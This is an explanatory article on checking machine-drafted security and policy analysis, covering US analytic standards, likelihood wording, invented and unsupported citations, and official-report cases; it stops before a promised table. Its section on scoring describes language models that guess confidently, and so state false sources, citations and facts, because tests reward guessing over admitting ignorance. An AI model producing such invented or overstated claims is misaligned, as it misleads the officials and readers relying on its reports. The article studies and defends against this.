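# Errors in machine-drafted security and policy analysis, and how to check for them

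## Machine-drafted analysis and the standards it must meet

Machine-drafted analysis is any assessment in which a language model wrote all or a substantial part of the text, whoever signs it. In security and policy work, the term covers intelligence reports, threat assessments, policy papers and the reports that ministries must submit to legislatures. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time; ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are chat services that run on such models. Officials use these services because they produce a readable draft in minutes. The drafts sometimes cite sources that do not exist, attach a real source to a claim it does not support, or state a forecast more confidently than the evidence allows. Machine errors have already reached decision-makers, in one case as a false report about a Chinese ship.

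Intelligence services wrote rules for good analysis long before language models existed. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires authors to distinguish between what a source reported, what they themselves assumed and what they concluded. Most errors in machine drafts are easiest to describe as confusing one of these with another.

### How a language model drafts a report

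In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The finished model contains those numbers, not a library of the training texts. If a user asks for a report on some country's navy and supplies nothing else, the model generates text typical of such reports. Facts that occurred often in training are usually right. References to obscure studies are less reliable, because the model has learned the form of a reference (surname, year, journal) and can fill it in with no record to consult. The model also has no information about events after its training ended.

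Many official drafts start instead from papers that the user supplies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the practice at the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), a public event in June. In his account, an official who must send Congress a yearly report loads all the papers and asks for a draft. The papers and the request form the model's context, which is the text it continues. The model can then copy figures from the papers instead of reconstructing them, and a reviewer can check the draft against the same papers. But the model still writes by prediction, and where the papers leave a gap, it may fill it from training without marking what it added. Information from long files can also be lost, because the software often splits them into pieces and gives the model only those that look relevant.

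In retrieval-augmented generation, software automatically searches a collection or the web and adds the passages it finds to the model's context before the model answers. When the Pentagon launched Gemini on GenAI.mil, its chat platform for staff, it praised this feature for grounding answers in stored Google search results and so preventing hallucinations, the common name for a model's inventions. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worried instead that search results entering their work by default would corrupt the data. Both views can be right, because retrieval can make a model less likely to invent information but may also lead it to repeat errors from the pages it retrieves.

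Given a question, a deep research agent makes a plan, turns it into search queries, opens some of the results, takes notes, searches again where the notes are thin, and writes a long report with citations. Each step reduces the material available to the next. The agent may read a qualification deep in a study but leave it out of its notes, so that the report matches the notes but misstates the study. A citation can also lead to a page that the agent opened but that does not contain the claim.

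In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026) calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that American intelligence has adopted. She also describes analysts' older duty to evaluate how a piece of intelligence came about as well as whether it is accurate. When a model drafts the analysis, the analyst must examine how the model produced each sentence in addition to how the source got its information.

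### How far machine drafting has spread

The fullest public figures concern GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reported that the platform had passed one million unique users by 9 February 2026. An official put the number at 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and it was 1.7 million around the end of June, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

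At the Hudson Institute event, Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 in December. That number falls between the April and June totals of everyone who had used the platform, so it is probably also a running total and not a daily count. The newest figure is larger, but it is a weekly count, which Graham (2026) reported in late September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Earlier that month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described how staff were given access to ChatGPT and Grok through the platform.

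These numbers count people who use the platform for any purpose, including writing memos, slides and job descriptions. Nobody has published the share of use that goes into analysis. The only evidence on that is anecdotes from officials, mostly about reports to Congress. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to a count by Congress's audit office cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). This growth helps explain the wish to save labour. Michael said that a report that used to take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told the Box Federal Summit in April that a short-handed team had used GenAI.mil to generate a report to Congress in about a week and judged it their best in five years, DefenseScoop reported.

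Neither man named the report. Both were promoting the platform, and the praise in Glassman's story came from the team that had produced the text. Michael did not break down his five hours, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from less typing and how much from less reading of the papers, during which an official would have noticed a mistake. When the moderator at the Hudson Institute asked about hallucinations, Michael answered that there are risks in everything, that 50,000 people had taken an hour of training, and that the rules resemble those for a web browser. The comparison is weak because the official will sign what the model writes, whereas a page shown in a browser was written by someone else who is responsible for it.

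The evidence from the CIA is one speech. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Deputy Director Michael Ellis said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Eight days later, the headline and opening line of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made a stronger claim, though the article's last paragraph says only "may be the first". A person could still have chosen the inputs, corrected the text and approved a report that the agency "used AI to generate". It is also unclear whether the report was finished analysis or a write-up of collected information, which matters because ICD 203 governs analysis. Ellis was more definite about the agency's plans. According to Semafor, "AI co-workers" will be part of every analytic platform at the agency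 within two years. Ellis said they will not think for the analysts but will help to draft key judgements and will compare drafts with tradecraft standards.

### The parts of an assessment

A key judgement packs several different things into very few words. The following example is invented, as are its country and port:

> Satellite images from 4 May show twelve landing craft at Port Amsel. Norland gathers such craft only for exercises, so it is likely to hold a landing exercise by the end of June. Confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one set of images.

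| Part | In the example | How it can fail while the other parts hold |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The satellite images of 4 May | No such images exist |
| Reported fact | Twelve landing craft at Port Amsel | The images exist and show four craft |
| Assumption | Norland gathers such craft only for exercises | Norland also gathers them for yearly repairs |
| Judgement | Norland will hold a landing exercise by the end of June | The craft are there for a real landing, which the author never considered |
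| Likelihood | "Likely" | The evidence supports no more than an even chance |
| Confidence | "Low", because of the single set of images | The draft has "high" although nothing was added to the evidence |

A reader who catches one of these failures learns little about the others. Comparing the sentence with the images would show whether the number of craft is right, but it wouldn't test the assumption about repairs. A correct forecast doesn't show that the analysis was sound, either. If Norland does hold its exercise in June, the forecast will have been right even if the model made up the images, and an office that scores only its forecasts would go on trusting the method that produced them.

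The assumption introduced by "since" reads as smoothly as the reported fact before it, so fluency doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart. A human author would normally remember whether the clause came from a report or from general background. With a machine draft, nobody has that memory, so the reviewer must work out the clause's origin from the text and the sources.

### The American analytic standards

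Congress called for formal checks on analytic tradecraft in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015. The new version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers every analytic product of the intelligence community. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and informed by all available sources of intelligence, and to meet nine tradecraft standards.

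Under those nine standards, a product should describe the quality and credibility of its sources, explain the uncertainty in its major judgements, distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. It should address what matters to its reader, and it should argue clearly, state its main message up front and acknowledge significant contrary information. It should also explain how its judgements agree with or differ from earlier published ones. The remaining two standards concern accuracy and the use of visual material.

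The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, the product should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. The Norland example does not meet this standard because it does not explain what twelve craft would mean if Norland also gathered them for repairs.

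The accuracy standard requires more than caution. Analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", so a model violates the directive if it hedges every sentence or if it hedges none. The standard on change is also hard for a model to meet, because any account of the agency's previous view is a guess unless someone supplies the earlier product. The directive warns against boilerplate in this standard.

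A language model can imitate the form of much of this by putting its message first, using the approved words for likelihood and adding a paragraph headed "Alternative hypotheses". Software that compares drafts with the standards, as Ellis envisages, could catch a missing likelihood word or section. But it could not establish whether the images show twelve craft, because that depends on the images and the software compares the draft only with the directive.

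ODNI assigned the duties in ICD 203 to people. Analysts receive yearly training in the standards, and each agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against them. The directive does not mention AI, which has prompted proposals to amend it, but it does not exempt any product based on how that product was written.

### Words for likelihood

For likelihood the directive prescribes two parallel sets of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities.

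| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The range for "likely" spans 25 percentage points and the range for "roughly even chance" only ten. The scale has no term for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to happen. The directive strongly encourages authors to use only one set of terms, and a product that mixes the two sets must include a notice that the paired terms mean the same thing.

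The idea behind such scales is older than the directive. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped build the CIA's estimating office, recalled an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent thought the drafters had a duty to decide how likely an attack was and then find language that conveyed exactly that judgment. The order matters for machine drafts because a language model can write "likely" when nobody has judged how likely the event is.

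Human analysts do not always keep to the scale either. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls it restrictive and cumbersome and thinks colleagues are "quite unlikely" to use it, by which the writer means less than 30 per cent of the time. This is one person's impression, not a count, but the passage itself appears to rank "likely" above "probable", although the directive gives both words the same range. Language models learn from ordinary English, which is full of such usage.

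### Why likelihood and confidence differ

Likelihood is the probability that an event will happen, such as Norland holding an exercise. Confidence describes how well supported that estimate is, based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

Suppose a laboratory has tested one coin and found it fair, while a second coin comes from a stranger and may have any bias. The best estimate for heads on the next toss is 50 per cent for both, but only the estimate for the tested coin rests on much evidence. If both coins then land heads twice, the estimate for the tested coin hardly changes. For the stranger's coin, if every possible bias was equally credible at the start, the estimate after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that gives 3/4, which changes the estimate from "roughly even chance" to "likely"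 after only two tosses.

Low confidence means that the next piece of evidence could change the estimate a great deal, and a minister may reasonably respond by waiting for another set of images. High confidence can accompany a low probability, as when an analyst is highly confident that an attack is very unlikely. Because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability", ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which is why the Norland example needed two sentences. A draft containing the phrase "we assess with high confidence that an exercise is likely" breaks the rule, and its reader cannot tell whether "high confidence" or "likely" should guide a decision.

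### The companion directive on sources

ICD 203 leaves the mechanics of sourcing to a second ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, explains that ICD 206 applies to "covered analytic products", which each agency designates in consultation with ODNI. Authors use the directive's source descriptors to tell readers what affects a source's credibility: its age, its access to the information, its possible bias or motive, and the chance that an adversary planted it. ICD 203 also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which briefly describes the overall strength of the source base and identifies which sources support the key judgements.

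The index of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a separate standard under ICD 206 for publicly available, commercially available and open-source information. Most of what a deep research agent finds on the web is information of this kind. A link at the end of a sentence identifies a page but does not show who wrote it, when, or how the writer could have known the information.

### Types of error

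The errors that machine drafts carry fall into six types, and one sentence can contain several of them.

- **Fabrication:** the model invents a source, a quotation, an event or a figure.
- **Unsupported claim:** the cited source exists but does not contain what the draft attributes to it.
- **Claim smoothing:** the draft restates a source's claim and loses its qualifications.
- **False source repeated accurately:** the draft matches its source, and the source is wrong or deceptive.
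- **Overstated judgement:** the likelihood or the confidence in the draft exceeds what the evidence supports.
- **Missing alternatives:** the draft offers one explanation or forecast and leaves out other plausible ones.

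## Invented sources

A fabricated source is an article, book, web page or other document that a language model cites but that never existed. The reference usually looks normal and often names a real journal, so a reader can detect the fabrication only by searching for the work.

Garbled references and dead links can look much the same in a footnote as fabricated sources. For example, a draft might state that Norland, the imaginary country in the earlier example, owns forty landing craft, and cite a 2021 article by Hale in a naval journal. If Hale wrote no such article, the model fabricated the source. If Hale published it two years earlier in another journal, the reference is garbled, and a librarian can repair it. If the footnote links to a page where the navy posted the article and later deleted it, the link is dead but the source was real. The claim about the landing craft may be true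 in all three cases.

Counts of "fake citations" often mix these faults. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined a report on AI agents by the consultancy KPMG. Only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. Some of the 40 wrong citations were wholly invented, while some gave a real work the wrong author or a paraphrased title, so it would be inaccurate to say that KPMG cited 40 works that do not exist.

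### Rare facts and errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chat services for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each service gave a different title, year and university, and all the titles and years were wrong.

The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains such answers by comparing two tasks. One is to produce a valid statement, and the other is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Producing is the harder task, because a model that produces only valid statements must in effect reject all the false ones. The authors therefore turn the model into a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They suppose that this judge faces a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The share that it sorts wrongly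 then sets a minimum for the model's own error rate:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The term δ measures calibration as the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the probability those statements have in the training text. Both subtracted terms are usually small, because a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers for every right one, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. So if the judge sorts 10 per cent of statements wrongly, at least about 20 per cent of what the model produces will be false.

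How often the judge fails depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. Birthdays don't, so a model can learn one only from a text that states it. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate that when a fifth of a sample consists of things seen only once, about a fifth of what comes next will be new.

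A model can learn the form of a reference, but no pattern determines who published which title in which year. Thousands of texts cite a famous paper, whereas a ministry's working paper may appear in a single bibliography, so a model has less chance to learn its details. Earlier studies of models working without search fit this account. In one, which Rao and colleagues summarise in the study described below, 90 per cent of the valid references that models produced were to the most-cited tenth of papers.

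The theorem is about base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. It does not show that invention is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it answered only the questions in its database and replied "I don't know" to all others.

The theory also uses "fact" in a narrow sense. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement in the collection of documents the training text comes from. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, so the paper predicts error rates above its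 minimum.

### Scoring that favours guesses

After the first stage, developers train a model further to make it more useful and accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that inventions survive this stage because of how developers measure progress. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

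Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 60 of the questions correctly without guessing. On each of the other 40, a guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. One model always guesses, and the other responds "I don't know".

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
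| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

With no penalty for errors, the model that made 30 false statements ranks higher. The last column follows the paper's proposal to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. At the 75 per cent threshold, a guess with a 25 per cent chance of being right loses two points on average, so the model scores better by not answering.

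Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt this rule. They doubt that adding special tests for hallucination would be enough, because a model that guesses would still lead the rankings developers care about most. They prove that guessing raises the score, but they don't measure how much finished models invent because of this incentive. Measuring that would require training the same model under both rules.

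### Invented and dead links in commercial systems

Web search should reduce invented sources, but it does not prevent them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links cited by these models and agents lead anywhere. They examined ten systems' answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English, mainly on finance, science and technology. They also gave three other models the 2,177 questions in ExpertQA, which come from specialists in 32 fields.

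A program requested each link. If the request failed, the program looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages dating back to the 1990s. A failed link counted as "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none. The table gives the results on DRBench in per cent.

| System | Links | Unreachable | No archived copy ("hallucinated") | Archived copy ("stale") |
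|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
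| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

These counts add up to 23,269 links, although the paper's abstract gives 53,090 for DRBench.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that make a single search (10.7 per cent against 4.8 per cent). They tested only two agents, however, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often, at 3.5 per cent, than six of the eight single-search models. The overall difference therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general. The researchers suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of pages it has read into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not confirm either idea without access to the systems.

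The number of links affects how much a reader has to check. Google's agent cited about 113 links per question, so an average report contained about 15 with no trace in the archive. OpenAI's agent cited about 41, including one or two with no trace.

For the four smaller OpenAI models in the table, every unreachable link also had no archived copy. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that those models wrote the addresses from memory rather than taking them from search results. But the samples are small, at 300 to 400 links each.

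On ExpertQA, the share of unreachable links ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. These figures do not separate invented links from pages that had gone offline. Single models varied more across fields, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in health care and medicine. Across all fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate at 4.2 per cent, against 8.5 for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 for Claude. The GPT-5.1 figure depends on how links to Reddit are counted. Reddit, a discussion site, blocks many automated requests and supplied 18 per cent of that model's links. These links were counted as working after a sample was checked by hand. Counting them all as unreachable would raise the rate to 26.7 per cent.

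The study reports its rates of invention as lower bounds, but its archive test can also overcount. The Wayback Machine has not copied every page, and a real page that it missed counts as invented once it goes offline. The systems tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The study also does not cover references without links, which are the usual form in printed policy papers.

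Earlier studies of models without web search found much higher rates. Rao and colleagues cite one in which 55 per cent of references from GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent from GPT-4 were fabricated, and another in which the rate ranged from 14 to 95 per cent across 13 models.

Invented references have also entered published research. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* cites a study in *Nature* that found at least one possibly invented citation in more than 2.5 per cent of papers from 2025, up from 0.3 per cent in 2024. These are shares of papers, so the share of all references would be much smaller.

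### Correcting links automatically

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a small program that applies the same two checks to any link. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so that each could test its links and replace the bad ones before finishing. The share of unreachable links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

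The improvement is large, but the final figures are uncertain. The paper's table of outcomes classes 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, while the text puts all of the model's unreachable links at 0.6 per cent. The table counts every link a model proposed, which may explain the difference. The program also left 10 to 20 per cent of links unclassified, mostly because sites blocked it or asked for payment. The authors opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89 per cent were working or merely blocked.

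GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, gained less from the tool. It called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. An office that adds a link checker to its drafting software would still need to confirm that the model acts on the results.

The experiment measured only whether links work. A model can pass by replacing an invented link with a working link to a page unrelated to the claim. The bad citation would then be harder to catch, because a reviewer who clicks the link will find a real page.

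### False references in official documents

False references have turned up in official documents in Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United States and the European Union. These cases were found only because someone happened to check, so they can't be used to estimate how common false references are in official documents. In most cases, the claim that a model invented the references is inferred from how the errors look.

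The consultancy Deloitte made the clearest admission, about a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The *Australian Financial Review* raised doubts about the report in August 2025, and academics alleged that it contained fake references and made-up quotations. In September, Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that "the use of the generative AI tools had resulted in inaccurate outputs", according to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, a survey of such cases. Deloitte said the errors were in the footnotes and reference list. It published a corrected version that month and later refunded part of its fee.

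Two months later the firm faced a similar complaint in Canada, over a 526-page health-care report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described several fake studies attributed to real researchers. A real name makes a fake reference more convincing, because a reader who looks up the researcher will find someone who works on the subject. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report. Bidders are now asked in Canadian tender documents to disclose how they intend to use AI.

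The confirmed use of AI at the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is narrower than the reported fault. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany became suspicious of two reports that ENISA published in October and November 2025. In one of them, 26 of 492 footnotes, or about 5 per cent, were incorrect, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which took the count from *Der Spiegel*. Links go dead for ordinary reasons, so this count alone cannot show that a model was involved. The researchers relied on the form of the web addresses. One supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", a common name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

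According to the summary above heise's article, ENISA officials admitted to "hallucinated sources". The statements quoted in the article mention only "deficiencies", "human errors" and the use of AI for "minor editorial revisions". Both accounts could be true, because a model that polishes a text writes out the whole text again, including the web addresses, and can change an address as it does so. Some of the 26 may therefore be damaged references to real pages.

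The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), now ends with a change log. Its two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, both read "References edited". The log does not show which footnotes changed or whether any statement in the text lost its support. In April 2026 the agency adopted a policy requiring people to verify the references and footnotes in its public reports (ENISA, 2026).

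South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, after the news site News24 found that at least six of the 67 academic works in its bibliography did not exist. ABP Live reports that the journals were real and that editors at several, including *AI & Society*, confirmed that they had never published the articles. *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* instead quotes News24 as calling several of the journals "completely fictitious". The editors' replies show that at least some of the journals exist.

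The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". This was an inference about his own department's document, and his wording did not rule out another cause.

In May 2025, the US president's Make America Healthy Again commission published a report on children's health that cited studies which do not exist and misstated authors or journals for others. *The Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses contained a marker often taken as a sign of copying from ChatGPT. The marker is good evidence that those references came from ChatGPT, but it does not show who or what wrote the surrounding text. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, spoke of "formatting issues", which could explain garbled references but not citations of nonexistent studies. A revised version appeared within hours.

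The most recent case reached a federal court. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices required grant recipients to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, checked the seven footnotes supporting the idea and reported in a sworn declaration that two of the cited articles appeared to be made up. Three more had real authors, but the journals named had never published them. Those authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, but these did not support HHS's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, although HHS had cited it on adolescents' decisions. Talmor did not challenge the other two footnotes.

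Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) quotes Judge Christopher Cooper's 19 August opinion in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. He called studies that appear not to exist, or not to support the point, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. Crosscheck overstates its evidence when it says that five of the seven citations "were not real", because that figure includes the three garbled ones.

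Cooper's legal reasoning does not depend on who or what wrote the footnotes. He wrote that HHS may hold its own views on preventing teenage pregnancy, but that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, forbids it to impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants. The law that created the programme reserves three quarters of its funding for approaches already proven effective. HHS had also applied the body literacy requirement to that portion, although it conceded in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy.

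### What a false footnote shows about the claim

An invented reference is strong evidence about how an office works, because nobody can have read the source and probably nobody tried to open it before publication. Heise's report quotes Christian Dietrich, one of the German researchers, as saying of ENISA's links, "All it would have taken was one click." An invented reference is also a reason to check a sample of the other footnotes, since a working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

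A false footnote is weaker evidence about the claim itself. A reader who trusted the claim because of its footnote should return to what they would have thought without it. ENISA's statement about the Russian group could still be correct and supported by a real Microsoft page at a different address. A false footnote should lower a reader's confidence most when a real source would have been hard to find, because a model asked to support a claim for which no evidence exists may invent a reference. That makes the false references in the HHS notices more damaging, because the department had itself described a near absence of standards in the field.

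Some sentences in a policy paper are proposals, which a citation can't prove or disprove. South Africa's draft proposed a national AI commission and an ethics board. Maruccia, in *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*, expected most such provisions to return in the revised version. Whether they are wise doesn't depend on the six invented articles, though the draft's argument for them might.

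Replacing an invented reference with a real one does not fully repair the passage. Even if the real study supports the claim, the author did not reach the claim from that study. Under the American analytic standards, it was an assumption presented as a reported fact. An office that searches only for a source that agrees with the claim is also likely to miss sources that contradict it. The author has to read the available sources and either rewrite the claim to match them or delete it.

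## Real sources that do not support the claim

A claim may be true even when it cites a real source that does not support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well deep research agents write investment reports. One agent wrote that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares and cited an article on the company's quarterly results. The article did not mention the number, though other evidence confirmed it.

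### Grades of support

A support check has more than two possible results, because a source can fall short of a claim in several ways.

| Grade | What a reviewer finds in the source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Information that cannot be true if the claim is true | A report dates the end of an inquiry to February, and the regulator's page gives November |
| Partly supported | Some parts of the claim but not others | A report describes a training method correctly but credits it to someone who did not write the cited paper |
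| On the topic but silent | The right subject, without the claim | The article on Amazon's results, which gives no number of shares |
| Supported only by joining two sources | Half of the claim, with the other half in another document | One paper puts twelve Norland landing craft in a port, another gives each craft room for 200 soldiers, and the draft states that Norland can land 2,400 |

In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) manually examined a report in which OpenAI's deep research agent credited a training method to the wrong person. That person had published a different paper on the same subject. Li and colleagues suspect that this paper was in the model's training data and that the model confused the two.

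A reviewer needs only one sentence from a source to prove that it contradicts a claim, but has to read the whole source to establish that it doesn't address the claim, because the missing number may be in a table or an appendix.

The landing craft calculation is reasonable only if both documents describe the same type of craft. Even then, neither document reports the total, which is a conclusion under the American analytic standards. The draft should therefore cite both documents and present 2,400 as the author's estimate.

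### A wrong closing date

The inquiry in the table is a case from Haque and colleagues' benchmark. An agent's report stated that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation. The report cited the CMA's own page on the case, but the timetable there lists both events under 3 November.

A reviewer can split the sentence into four parts and compare each with the page.

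| Part of the claim | What the CMA's page contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The CMA accepted commitments from Amazon | A published commitments decision | Supported |
| They concerned Amazon's marketplace | The name of the case | Supported |
| The CMA closed its investigation | "Investigation closed" | Supported |
| This happened in February 2024 | 3 November | Contradicted |

The extract that Haque and colleagues print gives no year, but the month it gives is not February, so the draft's date is wrong. The writer has to correct the date and then reread every sentence that depends on it, because a policy paper that used the closure to explain a later decision might have the two events in the wrong order.

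This error is much harder to spot than an invented source. The link works, so a link checker would pass it. The page belongs to the regulator and covers the right case. A reader who opens it to see whether the CMA closed the investigation will find that it did, and may well stop checking.

Checking every claim this closely takes a long time. In Li and colleagues' test, reports contained an average of 88 cited statements when written by OpenAI's agent and 96 when written by Google's. At five minutes each, checking 88 statements would take more than seven hours. Emil Michael says the Pentagon now produces a whole report to Congress in five hours.

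### Measuring support

Citation coverage is the share of claims needing a citation that have one. The support rate is the share of cited claims that their sources support.

citation coverage = claims with a citation ÷ claims that need one

support rate = cited claims that the source supports ÷ claims with a citation

Multiplying the two gives the share of claims that a reader could confirm from the sources provided, out of all claims that need a citation. Researchers usually call this citation recall.

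Suppose a draft on Norland's navy makes ten claims that need a citation, and two have no citation. Of the other eight, four are each fully supported by a single source. One needs two sources, and the draft cites both. One is only partly supported, one cites a source that covers the topic but does not address the claim, and one contradicts its source. Coverage is 8/10, or 80 per cent. The support rate depends on what the reviewer accepts as support.

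| What the reviewer accepts | Supported claims | Support rate | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a single source that bears out the whole claim | 4 | 4/8 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Also two cited sources that do so together | 5 | 5/8 = 62.5% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Also partial support | 6 | 6/8 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

Two careful reviewers could therefore publish rates 25 points apart for the same text. An author can also raise the support rate by removing citations. If the author deletes the footnote under the contradicted claim, the rate in the middle row rises from 5/8 to 5/7, or 71 per cent, although the false claim is still in the draft. Coverage drops to 70 per cent and citation recall stays at 50 per cent, so an office should record coverage as well as support.

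These measures also give every claim the same weight, so a wrong date in a background paragraph counts as much as a wrong number supporting a key judgement.

### Fourteen models and three tests

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), a study by researchers at the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measures broken links separately from unsupported facts. The researchers ran 14 models as deep research agents and tested each pair of claim and citation in three ways. For "Link Works", a program opened the address. For "Relevant Content", another model judged whether the page covered the claim's topic. For "Fact Check", a model compared the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page. A claim passed "Fact Check" if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and failed if the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left the matter uncertain.

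The table gives the share of pairs that passed each test, in per cent.
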